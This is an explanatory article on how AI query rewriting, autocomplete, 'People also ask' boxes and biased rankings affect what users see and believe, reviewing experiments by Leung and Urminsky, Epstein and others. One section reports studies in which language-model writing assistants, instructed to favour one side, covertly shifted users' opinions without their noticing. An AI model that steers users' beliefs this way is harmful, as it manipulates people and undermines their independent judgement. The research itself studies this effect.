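# How AI query reformulation can shift user beliefs and information exposure

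## How a question becomes a search, an answer and a belief

Query reformulation means replacing or adding to a person's search words before a search system runs them. Search engines have long done this in small ways, such as correcting spelling. AI assistants such as ChatGPT go much further. They take a request written in ordinary sentences, write their own search queries from it, and compose an answer from the pages that come back. A system that answers this way instead of listing links is usually called generative search. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* reported that one such system, the company's conversational AI Mode, had more than one billion monthly users.

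The wording of a query affects which pages a system finds, and those pages affect what the reader comes to believe. Whoever changes the wording therefore has some influence over belief, though it may be slight. To measure that influence, researchers have to separate it from the effects of the person's earlier opinions, the ranking of the pages and the way an assistant writes its answer.

### The chain from question to belief

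A search starts with something a person wants to know, which may be no more than a vague worry that their coffee habit is harming their heart. The person then types a question, such as "Is coffee bad for my heart?" This wording already leaves out details such as their blood pressure and how many cups they drink, and "bad" tilts the question towards harm.

The next step is the query, which is the text sent to a search system, whoever wrote it. An assistant's query usually differs from what the user typed, whereas on an older search engine the two are usually the same. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the assistants' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People also shorten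 their requests when they write their own queries, typically to between two and four terms, but an assistant does the shortening for them and so decides which parts of the request matter.

The query determines which pages the system retrieves, so small differences in wording can change the results. An assistant could turn the coffee question into "coffee heart benefits", "coffee heart risks" or "coffee and heart health".

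- The "benefits" query could return an article in The Independent about coffee and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It covers research presented at a 2025 cardiology meeting, along with earlier work that linked one to three cups a day to a lower risk among male doctors.
- The "risks" query could return the American Heart Association's *People with very high blood pressure may want to go easy* (2022). In that study of 18,609 Japanese adults, people with severe hypertension who drank two or more cups a day had twice the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease of those who drank none.
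- The broad query could return the American Heart Association's *Is coffee bad for your heart?* (2026). Its summary is that, for most adults, up to 400 milligrams of caffeine a day from coffee without added sugars (as much as five cups) does not increase cardiovascular risk, though the high doses in energy drinks may harm the heart.

These pairings are illustrative and don't come from a logged search. All three pages can be accurate because they concern different people and outcomes. A healthy reader who sees only the hypertension study might give up coffee for no good reason. But a broad query is not always better, because a reader with severe hypertension needs that study and might be falsely reassured by a summary written for most adults.

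The "benefits" and "risks" queries are directionally narrow, meaning that each presumes one side of the question. When someone's request is based on the assumption that coffee is harmful, the 2026 summary is counter-evidence, or retrievable evidence against that assumption.

After retrieval, the system shows the person a list or an answer. This step determines information exposure, meaning the sources, claims and viewpoints the person sees, which can be far narrower than what the system retrieved. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited about 13% of the web addresses its searches returned, Grok under 2% and DeepSeek 34%. They also found that at least 15 to 20% of the claims in the assistants' answers matched no page that the assistant had cited or retrieved. Those claims probably came from the model's training, so a different query might not have changed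 them.

The last link is the belief the person holds afterwards. The answer's style can affect this belief independently of the pages, so two answers written from the same pages could change it by different amounts. An experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured people's beliefs before and after they read an AI response, and tested whether the response's level of detail and confidence made a difference. In the fact-checking task, participants' ratings clustered more strongly at the extremes of the scale after they saw the AI's suggestion.

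People often go through this chain more than once. *Models of Information Seeking*, from Search User Interfaces, describes how searchers compare the results with their goal and reword the query if the gap is too wide. An assistant can do this by itself. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". This saves the researcher work, but it also removes a chance to notice that the first results were lopsided.

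A system can intervene at nearly every step from question to belief. In a 2022 perspective piece for the Royal Society, the computer scientist Derek McAuley pointed to suggestions that appear during typing, paid placements at the top of the results, and past searches that alter later ones. Some of these interventions change the query, while others change what the same query returns, and researchers studying belief have to distinguish between the two.

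### Who changes the query, and who can see the change

Interventions on the query itself differ in who decides and in what the user can see.

| Intervention | Who decides which words run | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Search suggestion | The user, who can take it or ignore it | The proposed query, before the search |
| Announced correction | The system, though the user can reverse it | A notice with the results |
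| Inspectable rewrite | The system | The rewritten query, for a user who looks for it |
| Hidden rewrite | The system | The answer and perhaps its sources |

Autocomplete is the most familiar search suggestion. Google bases its predictions on real searches that match what the user has started typing, and also considers language, location, trending interest and the user's past searches. Related questions and proposed follow-ups are also suggestions, because no search runs until the user chooses one.

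A search engine can suggest a different spelling or correct the query automatically. According to Google, one in ten queries contains a misspelling. When its system has fairly high confidence in the intended word, it shows a "did you mean" suggestion and leaves the choice to the user. When confidence is very high, it runs the corrected query at once, tells the user and offers a way to return to the original query. Google gives the example of "average home coast", which its system corrects to "average home cost".

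Microsoft's Copilot turns a prompt into a short query for the Bing search engine, and users can see the exact query through a Sources button under the answer, according to Microsoft's support pages. In an example from Microsoft's technical documentation, a user who is considering buying a company called Fabrikam asks for financial information about it, including its business strategy. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", leaving out the possible purchase. According to the same documentation, users can see the queries only in the chat product, where they remain available for 24 hours, and not when they use Copilot inside Word.

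ChatGPT comes closer to the hidden kind. OpenAI states that it "typically rewrites your query" when it uses outside search providers. The rewriting can draw on memory, the details about a user that an assistant stores for later requests. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI's instructions explain how to open the cited sources but describe no way to view the rewritten query. Amani and colleagues could count the queries because they are kept in records, but few users will ever read them.

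Silent reformulation, which covers the last two rows of the table, is rewriting that users don't see or would notice only if they looked for it. It includes much query fan-out, in which the system splits one request into several queries and merges the results into one answer. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* says AI Mode does this "behind the scenes".

Much silent rewriting is helpful, and most people would probably want the rewrite in the restaurant example, but users have little chance of catching a bad one. Findings about the effects of suggestions may not apply to hidden rewriting. Its effect could be larger, because users can reject a suggestion that looks slanted but not a rewrite they never see. It could also be smaller, because a visible suggestion such as "coffee heart attack" may worry a person who never runs the search, which a hidden query cannot do. Only experiments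 on hidden rewriting can determine which.

### Two forms of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour existing beliefs. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) distinguishes two forms, which act at different points in the chain from question to belief.

One form affects how people ask questions. They tend to frame them so that a "yes" would support their hunch. For example, someone who suspects that coffee harms the heart types "coffee heart damage" and gets pages about damage. The person may be curious and have no wish to avoid the other side. The other form affects how people weigh evidence. Leung and Urminsky cite a classic experiment on capital punishment in which participants read mixed evidence, mostly acknowledged the part that supported their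 existing view, and ignored or dismissed the rest.

If a person asks one-sided questions but reads the results fairly, a broader query, or broader results for the same query, should be enough to change the person's mind where the evidence warrants it. If the person discounts unwelcome evidence, broader results may not help. Leung and Urminsky call the first situation the "narrow search effect", in which prior beliefs shape the query, the query narrows the results, and the results leave the beliefs largely unchanged. They argue that this is common for everyday topics, and that broadening may work less well on politically polarized ones.

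When an AI assistant writes the search queries, it chooses the wording instead of the user. It can broaden a one-sided request, but it can also narrow an even-handed one, so that an unbiased user ends up with a one-sided search. The user still weighs the results, and rewriting the query does not directly change how they do that.

### How to read the measurements

If people who search for "coffee heart risks" come away more worried than people who search for "coffee heart benefits", that is weak evidence that the query worried them, since worried people are probably more likely to search for risks. A randomized experiment deals with this problem by assigning queries by chance, so the groups hold similar beliefs on average before they search. If their beliefs differ afterwards by more than chance would readily produce, the assigned query is the likely cause.

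In one experiment, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned participants to search Google for the health benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both. They then measured participants' beliefs about caffeine on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers were more favourable. The group averages were 5.06 for benefits, 4.43 for both and 3.51 for risks.

Cohen's d turns such gaps into a standard unit, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread within the groups:

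d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

The benefits group averaged 0.63 points above the group that searched for both. Dividing this by the standard deviation of individual answers, roughly 1.4 points, gives a d of 0.45. The risks group averaged 0.92 points below the group that searched for both, a d of 0.60. Between benefits and risks the d was 1.08. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If one person is drawn at random from each of two groups and there is no effect, each has a 50% chance of holding the more favourable view. If the answers follow a bell curve, the person from the higher-scoring group has the more favourable view about 62% of the time when d is 0.45, and about 78% of the time when d is 1.08.

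The same experiment yields 0.45 when the benefits query is compared with a balanced query, but 1.08 when it is compared with its opposite. Few real rewrites turn a query into its opposite, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what rewriting might do.

An assigned query might also influence people by hinting at an answer. To test this, Leung and Urminsky gave another 251 people one of the same three caffeine queries but showed everyone identical results. Beliefs did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.52, meaning that if the wording had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time). This suggests that the search results caused the earlier difference in beliefs, although a test with about 84 people per group could miss a small effect of the wording alone.

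The Jaccard index measures something earlier in the chain, the overlap between two sets of pages. It is the number of pages that appear in both sets, divided by the number of different pages in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. If two queries return ten pages each and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each query's pages are shared. Sets of unequal size cannot score 1. Amani and colleagues counted about 43 results per prompt for ChatGPT and 17 for Claude, so even if ChatGPT's results included all of Claude's, the index would be only about 0.38. The index also ignores the pages' order and content, so two sets with no page in common may still support the same conclusion.

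A low Jaccard index therefore shows that a rewrite changed which pages were retrieved, but not whether it changed anyone's beliefs. To attribute a change in belief to the query, an experiment must randomly vary only the query and keep the request, the search engine and the method of writing the answer fixed. Comparisons between whole AI search products rarely meet that standard because the products differ in all of these at once. Such a comparison may find a real effect on belief without showing how much of it came from the query.

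## How visible suggestions change searches and opinions

A search suggestion changes a query only if the user accepts it, so researchers can study its influence in two steps. They can count how often people click suggestions, then test whether those people's opinions change. The evidence on clicks is much stronger because companies log clicks from millions of users. The evidence on opinions comes from experiments that questioned a few hundred or a few thousand people, usually within minutes of the search.

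### How autocomplete picks and removes suggestions

Autocomplete began in 2004 as an optional feature created by the Google engineer Kevin Gibbs, and Google turned it on for everyone in 2008. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) describes how it works at a large Chinese technology company whose app combines search with news, video and e-books. The company's software builds a pool of phrases from sources such as the articles and videos in its news feed. When a user starts typing, it selects phrases from the pool and ranks them by what it predicts the user wants to click. Someone who types "covid" typically sees ten suggestions, such as "What does a covid-19 Ag mean?"

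The ranking is designed to attract clicks, which doesn't guarantee an accurate or balanced list. Money may also influence the ranking, as the company eventually wants to sell suggestions that include brand logos and shop websites.

Smaller search services often take candidate suggestions from larger ones. DuckDuckGo, for example, can get suggestions from Bing, so Bing's decisions about what to suggest may affect people who never use Bing.

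Companies also remove suggestions. Google has said that it won't show predictions that are "offensive or disparaging when displayed in conjunction with a person's name". That rule became controversial in June 2016, when the news outlet SourceFed posted a video claiming that Google hid negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023) reproduces screenshots from that August of the suggestions for "hillary clinton is". All ten of Yahoo's suggestions and seven of Bing's eight were negative, while Google offered only "hillary clinton is winning" and "hillary clinton is awesome".

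Google denied altering suggestions to favour any candidate. Its rule about names could explain the difference only if Google applied it to everyone, and exceptions are easy to find. In July 2020, for example, Google suggested "trumpisanidiot". A filter might miss an insult written without spaces, so a few screenshots cannot show whether Google favoured a candidate or enforced its rule inconsistently.

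Users can judge the suggestions that appear on the screen but have no way to notice any that a company has removed.

### What a change in suggestions does to clicks

Lei and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the contents of the list matter, a 108-day field experiment with the Chinese company. The company randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into two groups. One group continued to get suggestions drawn from both the company's own candidates and those of a leading search engine's autocomplete service. The other group got suggestions drawn only from the company's own candidates. The ranking algorithm and the app's appearance stayed the same, so only the supply of candidates differed.

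Users without the outside candidates clicked suggestions 4.6% less often than users with them, or about 95 times for every 100. The gap was 8.1 to 9% in the first three weeks and 3.6 to 4.5% in the last three or four. Lei and colleagues think it narrowed because the company's own search data accumulated and improved its predictions. A two-week trial would have made the long-run effect look about twice as large.

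Lei and colleagues also estimated that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions leads to a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result. The 4.6% drop in the experiment therefore implies a fall of about 0.85%. They used instrumental variables, a method that here relies only on the variation produced by the random cut-off, to avoid confusing the effect of suggestions with the habits of people who click a lot. The method assumes that the cut-off affected clicks on the top result only through suggestions, which is plausible because the outside service supplied nothing else.

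Both groups saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment measures the value of a better list, not of having a list at all. It did not use slanted suggestions or ask users what they believed. It still shows that a substantial change in the supply of suggestions can produce a real but small change in what a very large population clicks.

### "People also ask" boxes

Google and Bing also suggest whole questions in a box titled "People also ask". Clicking a question reveals a short answer and can bring up more questions. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), the designers assume that the ordinary results often meet the user's current need, so the box offers questions the user might ask next.

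A box like this might broaden a one-sided search. Pothirattanachaikul tested this in two experiments in Japan in 2019, reported in *A Study on Understanding and Encouraging Alternative Information Search*. In one, 248 people each researched three health questions, such as whether acupuncture relieves back pain, on a search engine built for the study. They rated their belief before and after each search on a four-point scale from "no" to "yes". They saw no box for one question. For the other two, they saw a box of four related questions, with the answers that agreed with their prior belief either first or last.

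Participants ran an average of 2.37 queries without the box and 1.80 with it. So a feature meant to continue the search shortened it, at least in number of queries. This isn't necessarily bad, since a person who finds a good answer has less reason to keep searching.

Only about 20% of participants clicked the box. Among them, people whose first answer contradicted their belief went on to open fewer pages than people whose first answer agreed with it (4.40 against 5.54), and spent less time on the task (about seven minutes against more than nine). Pothirattanachaikul had expected the reverse, because in an earlier experiment people searched more when a contradictory page appeared among the ordinary results. One explanation is that people who got a contradictory answer from the box took it as a sign that the results were poor.

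The experiment didn't confirm any effect on beliefs. Among people who initially leaned towards "yes", all 20 who first read an agreeing answer stayed on that side, compared with 14 of the 23 who first read a disagreeing one. This difference looks like persuasion, but the groups were small and the overall statistical test narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

In the other experiment, with 257 people, some boxes included a question about a different remedy, such as insoles for back pain. Participants who saw such a question ran fewer queries (2.02 versus 2.37) but submitted more pages as evidence for their conclusion (2.15 versus 1.87). Again, there was no confirmed effect on beliefs. Few people opened the answers in either experiment, so neither could rule out a moderate effect on those who did.

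### The Search Suggestion Effect

The psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology argue that negative suggestions attract more clicks than neutral or positive ones, and that people who click them read unfavourable pages. A search engine could therefore help a candidate by hiding negative suggestions about that candidate but not about the opponent. Epstein and colleagues call the resulting influence on opinions and votes the Search Suggestion Effect.

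*Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) reports four experiments on the first part of this argument, each with about 300 people from across the United States.

| What participants saw | What they clicked |
|---|---|
| Suggestions about the two 2016 vice-presidential nominees, with or without a negative one such as "Tim Kaine scandal" | The negative suggestion drew about 40% of clicks |
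| A negative term alongside four different neutral terms | The negative term drew more clicks the higher it stood in the list |
| Terms chosen to control for how common and how emotionally arousing they were | A very negative term such as "suicide" drew more clicks than "fashion" or "holiday" |
| Lists of different lengths | Four suggestions best combined a high chance of clicking the list with a strong pull from the negative term |

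In the test with the nominees, participants could choose one of four suggestions or type their own words, so random choice would have given the negative suggestion 20% of clicks. Participants clicked it about five times as often as the neutral suggestion that replaced it in the comparison list, and undecided voters clicked it more than ten times as often. Partisans clicked the negative suggestion less when it concerned their own side's nominee, which is consistent with confirmation bias.

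In the experiment, a longer list made people more likely to click a suggestion but less drawn to any single negative one. Google usually showed four suggestions on computers from about 2010 until October 2017, when it moved to ten. If the experiment is right, Google's current desktop list is less suited to steering people than the old one.

These four experiments show fairly convincingly that people prefer negative suggestions, but they measured only choices from a list. In ordinary use, people often ignore the list. A manuscript on the experiments, included in Epstein's 2023 testimony, cites an estimate that people click a suggestion in about 23% of their searches.

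### Where the 90/10 figure comes from

In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) base their claim about votes on a fifth experiment, with 661 people from 49 US states. Participants read basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, a choice on which most Americans would have no fixed view. They then stated their preferences, used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes, and stated their preferences again.

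For most groups, the search bar already contained one candidate's name, with four suggestions beneath it. The researchers set positive suggestions to lead to results that favoured the named candidate, and negative ones to lead to results that favoured the opponent. A control group saw no suggestions and went straight to biased results.

| Suggestions shown | Change in support for the named or favoured candidate |
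|---|---|
| None (control group) | +37.1% |
| Four positive | +35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | +1.8% |
| Four negative | −43.4% |

Epstein and colleagues added the 35.6% gain to the 43.4% loss to get a margin of 79%, which they rounded to 80%. They said this effect could turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into a 90/10 split.

No group in the experiment reached a 90/10 split. The conversion works only if the percentages are relative increases, so that a gain of 35.6% takes a candidate from 50 voters in every 100 to about 68. By the same calculation, the four negative suggestions would leave the opponent with about 72. To reach 90, voters would have to search for both candidates, and the effects of the two searches would have to add up in full. But some of the people the second search might persuade would already have changed sides after the first. If each search persuaded a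 fixed share of the remaining voters, the split would be about 82/18.

The 90/10 figure also assumes that the opponent's list contains only negative suggestions. Epstein and colleagues describe their method as hiding negative suggestions for one candidate while allowing "one or more" for the other. With a single negative suggestion for the opponent, their own addition gives a margin of about 34 points, or a 67/33 split. This is no larger than the shift in the control group, which saw biased results but no suggestions.

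The row with one negative suggestion best shows how the suggestions themselves affected opinions. More than 40% of clicks in that group went to the negative suggestion. If 43% of people followed it and shifted as the all-negative group did, while the rest shifted as the all-positive group did, the net change would be about +1.6%, close to the observed +1.8%. The suggestions seem to have changed opinions almost entirely by determining which set of biased results a person read.

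No group in the experiment saw suggestions that led to balanced results, so the experiment cannot show how far a slanted list of suggestions would change votes on a search engine with even-handed results. A real search for "Tim Kaine scandal" might return accusations, but it might also return a fact-check that clears him. This point remains unsettled, even though a later version of the suggestion research was peer-reviewed and published in *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024).

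### The effect of biased rankings

The shift in the control group is an example of what Epstein and Ronald Robertson named the search engine manipulation effect. People tend to click and trust the results near the top of a page, so a search engine can influence them by moving up pages that favour one candidate. This changes the results without changing the query.

Epstein and Robertson tested the idea in five experiments with 4,556 participants, published in 2015. Participants compared two candidates before and after using a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same pages, but the order favoured one candidate, the other or neither. The researchers found that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and they put the shift at up to 80% in some demographic groups. A 2017 replication with 3,600 participants found the effect again.

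Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, extended the research beyond voting with three experiments on 1,137 US residents. Epstein is an author of all three sets of experiments, so they provide less independent confirmation than their combined size suggests. The basic result is still unsurprising, since people who know little about a choice and spend 15 minutes reading mostly favourable pages about one option will probably come to prefer it.

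### From mock elections to real ones

Epstein draws much stronger conclusions about real elections. In December 2023, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016. He warned that without a monitoring system, it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election.

Researchers did not observe those votes changing in any experiment. The laboratory participants were mostly Americans choosing between Australian politicians, and the mock search engine was almost their only source of information. Real voters also hear from friends, news outlets and the campaigns themselves, and many have supported the same party for years. One of the 2015 experiments did recruit voters in India during the 2014 national election. The shift there was smaller, and the researchers asked people right after searching how they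 would vote but did not record how they actually voted.

Smaller effects could still decide a close race. Suppose one voter in ten is undecided, and slanted suggestions and results together produce a 34-point margin among them. That would add 3.4 points to the margin in the whole electorate. But this calculation assumes that the laboratory effect survives weeks of competing information and that the search engine shows every undecided voter the same slant. The experiments tested neither assumption.

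Epstein also campaigns on the issue. The 2023 testimony described technology monopolies as "an existential threat to our country" and included an appeal to fund Epstein's own monitoring system. In *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein (2024) asked for $50 million to make that system permanent. A researcher who found such effects might well feel obliged to campaign, and advocacy doesn't invalidate the experiments, but it does make independent replication more valuable, particularly for the vote estimates.

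Responding to the 2015 research, a Google spokesperson told Adam Rogers of *Wired* that the company has an interest in delivering only unbiased results because its reputation depends on users' trust, Smithsonian Magazine reports. That gives Google a reason to avoid deliberate favouritism, but it is less reassuring about accidental bias. Rogers pointed out that even unintentionally raising one result above another could have large effects when so many people use the same search engine.

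### Biased suggestions in writing tools

The best evidence that visible AI suggestions can change opinions comes from research on writing. Some email and word-processing programs suggest the next words of a sentence, which the writer can accept or ignore. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose assistant was biased toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side, and were also more likely to say they held that view.

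*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two larger follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5 and could insert them by pressing the tab key. The researchers had instructed the model to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without assistance. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion of testing on a five-point scale, and the researchers mixed in unrelated questions to disguise the purpose.

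People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's full range. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the shift did not come only from reading new arguments. Something about seeing the arguments while writing an essay made them more persuasive.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions also differed from those of the control group. Seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to change opinions. This comparison is weaker than the main one, though, because these people chose to decline every suggestion and may have differed from the control group in other ways.

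The other experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some had a GPT-4 writing assistant whose suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Their opinions shifted towards the assistant's position, and the control group's did not.

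About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Telling people about the bias, before or immediately after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," senior researcher Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments did not test how long the new opinions lasted.

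These results show that suggestions can change people's minds without their noticing, even when people can see the suggestions and are free to reject them. But the results don't transfer easily to search. Essay writers have to take a position, and a 24-word suggestion can contain a complete argument, such as that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. Search suggestions are usually only a few words long, and a user can choose "death penalty deterrence" without taking a position.

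This difference matters because of the three possible explanations Williams-Ceci lists for the essay effect, which the experiments could not distinguish. People might adjust their opinions to match what they had written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They might also infer their opinions from their own words, as an observer would. Both explanations depend on having written something that looks like a statement of belief, which a query generally isn't. The third is that biased suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind more readily. A search suggestion could do that too, though more weakly. However, the caffeine test in which Leung and Urminsky showed everyone identical results suggests that a query works mainly through the pages it returns.

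## How the wording of a query changes what people believe

The caffeine experiments are part of a larger project in which Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They tested whether people's beliefs affect the queries they write, and whether those queries then affect what they believe. They preregistered 14 of the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

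### How beliefs shape queries

Leung and Urminsky used Google Trends to compare states' searches between the 2020 US presidential election and the inauguration in January 2021. They found that the higher a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases about Biden. The correlation across the states and Washington, DC, was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because the data compare states, they can't show how any individual's belief affected a search.

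To study individuals, the researchers asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future price of gas, and then had them write Google queries on those topics. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each query on a seven-point scale. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned in one direction. Queries tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the tendency was weak. The correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.24, so prior belief accounted for about 2 to 6% of the variation in the queries' direction.

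The link was stronger when people chose their own subject. Another 713 participants each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then wrote a query about it. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Only 8% said they had written their query to confirm a belief, and leaving them out barely changed the correlation (0.31). In the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Should AI Disagree with You?*, Urminsky says that people bring preconceptions into their questions "without necessarily intending to". That fits the data, although people may be reluctant to admit that they were looking for agreement.

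One-sided queries about caffeine are about as common on Google as they were in the experiment. Independent raters judged 26% of the 73 caffeine-related queries that people enter on Google at least 1,000 times a month to be directionally narrow, compared with 25% in the experiment. So people usually ask fairly neutral questions about caffeine, and the narrow search effect concerns the minority who ask one-sided ones.

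### What opposite queries do to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky next assigned queries at random instead of letting participants choose them. Each of 1,658 people received one of two opposite queries on one of the six topics, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Participants ran the query on Google, uploaded a screenshot of the results and gave their opinion. In a separate experiment on four of the topics, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of the two queries.

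| Topic | Share of people's own queries that were one-sided | Correlation between belief and query | Gap after opposite Google queries (d) | Gap after opposite ChatGPT answers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
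| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Impact of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

Beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned query on all six topics. The gap was smallest for crime, where a random person from the group that searched for rising crime would expect more crime than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. For nuclear energy, the corresponding figure is about 84%.

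These gaps are probably larger than those ordinary searches produce. Few people choose a query as blunt as "Nuclear energy is bad", and 83% of the participants who wrote their own query on that topic wrote a neutral one. Only the caffeine experiment included a balanced query, so for the other topics we can't tell how far each query shifted people's beliefs compared with a neutral one.

The ChatGPT experiment used GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers without searching the web. The answers included the opposing view. For example, when asked about the benefits of caffeine, ChatGPT added that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Beliefs still differed by about half a standard deviation on three topics. On nuclear energy, the difference was much smaller than after Google searches, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers mentioned both sides. However, the two experiments had different participants.

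The caffeine figure can't be right as printed. The paper reports a d of 0.1 for caffeine and a p below 0.001 for every topic. With about 97 people per group, a d of 0.1 would give a p of roughly 0.5, and p could fall below 0.001 only if d were at least about 0.48. The other three figures fit their p-values, so the overall finding doesn't depend on this one.

In the caffeine test where everyone saw identical results, the wording alone had no detectable effect. A comparison of two of its groups had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, so the test would almost certainly have detected a wording effect anywhere near the original experiment's gap of 1.08. Most of that gap must therefore have come from the pages. However, nobody in the test had written the query themselves.

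Search results can also influence what people do. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 346 undergraduates to search for the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version over the decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks. This is a useful check on the other studies, because people who change their rating on a scale may only be repeating what they have just read. But the students chose right after searching, and choosing between free drinks is a low-stakes decision. None of these experiments tested whether the new beliefs lasted.

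### How far a broader search loosens a belief

If one-sided queries keep people from changing their beliefs, a broad query should lead them to change their beliefs somewhat. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 751 people, who rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a query of their own. Half then searched Google with their own query, while the other half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

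When people used their own queries, two who started one point apart on the belief scale ended about 0.64 points apart on average. With the broad query, that final gap was about 0.55 points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029) but modest. It was about a seventh of the 0.64-point gap, or a little over a fifth using the paper's direct estimate of the difference, 0.14.

The researchers also estimated that the direction of the person's query accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. This may be too low, since a rater's score captures a query's slant only roughly. Even so, most of the persistence of belief in this experiment did not come from one-sided queries. Some of it is reasonable, because a person who has read about caffeine for years shouldn't discard that knowledge after one search.

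Search behaviour can change without beliefs changing much. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* found that a negative confirmation bias led people who were less skilled with online health information to view fewer pages that contradicted their belief, while more skilled people viewed more of them. Neither a positive nor a negative bias made much difference to how far beliefs moved during the task.

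In one experiment, searching again did not clearly help people correct a narrow search. Leung and Urminsky asked half of a group of 130 people to run a second caffeine search. The correlation between their beliefs before and after searching was 0.73, compared with 0.58 for people who searched once. If anything, beliefs were more stable among people who searched twice, but the difference was within the range of chance. With about 65 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the second search.

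A larger experiment suggests that the first search affects attitudes most. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, had 1,321 people search three times on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Participants picked queries from a list, but the researchers chose the results and their order regardless of the query. Most of the change in attitude came after the first query, although some people also shifted after the second or third. An assistant that starts with a one-sided search may therefore have trouble correcting its effect later. But attitudes may also have changed most after the first query because the first few pages contain most of what is new to the reader.

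Considering the opposite query reduces the effect of wording more than repeating the search does. In another experiment, Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. They asked everyone how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite query, half before searching and half after they had searched and rated their beliefs. Beliefs after the two queries differed by 1.67 points on the seven-point scale among people asked afterward, but by only 0.87 points among those asked first. Asking the question first thus removed about half of the effect without adding any search results. This depends on people knowing which query ran, so it would be of little use when an AI reformulates a query without telling them.

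The other option is to change the results without relying on the user. Leung and Urminsky tested this in experiments where the system secretly replaced or broadened the search. These experiments are directly relevant to hidden query rewriting.

Most of this evidence concerns topics on which people are willing to change their minds. The researchers chose caffeine for their later studies partly because they expected views about it to be easy to change. They warn that the effect may not extend to polarized topics, or to subjects on which every query returns similar, balanced pages. A broad query also doesn't help someone who only wants to know the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower.

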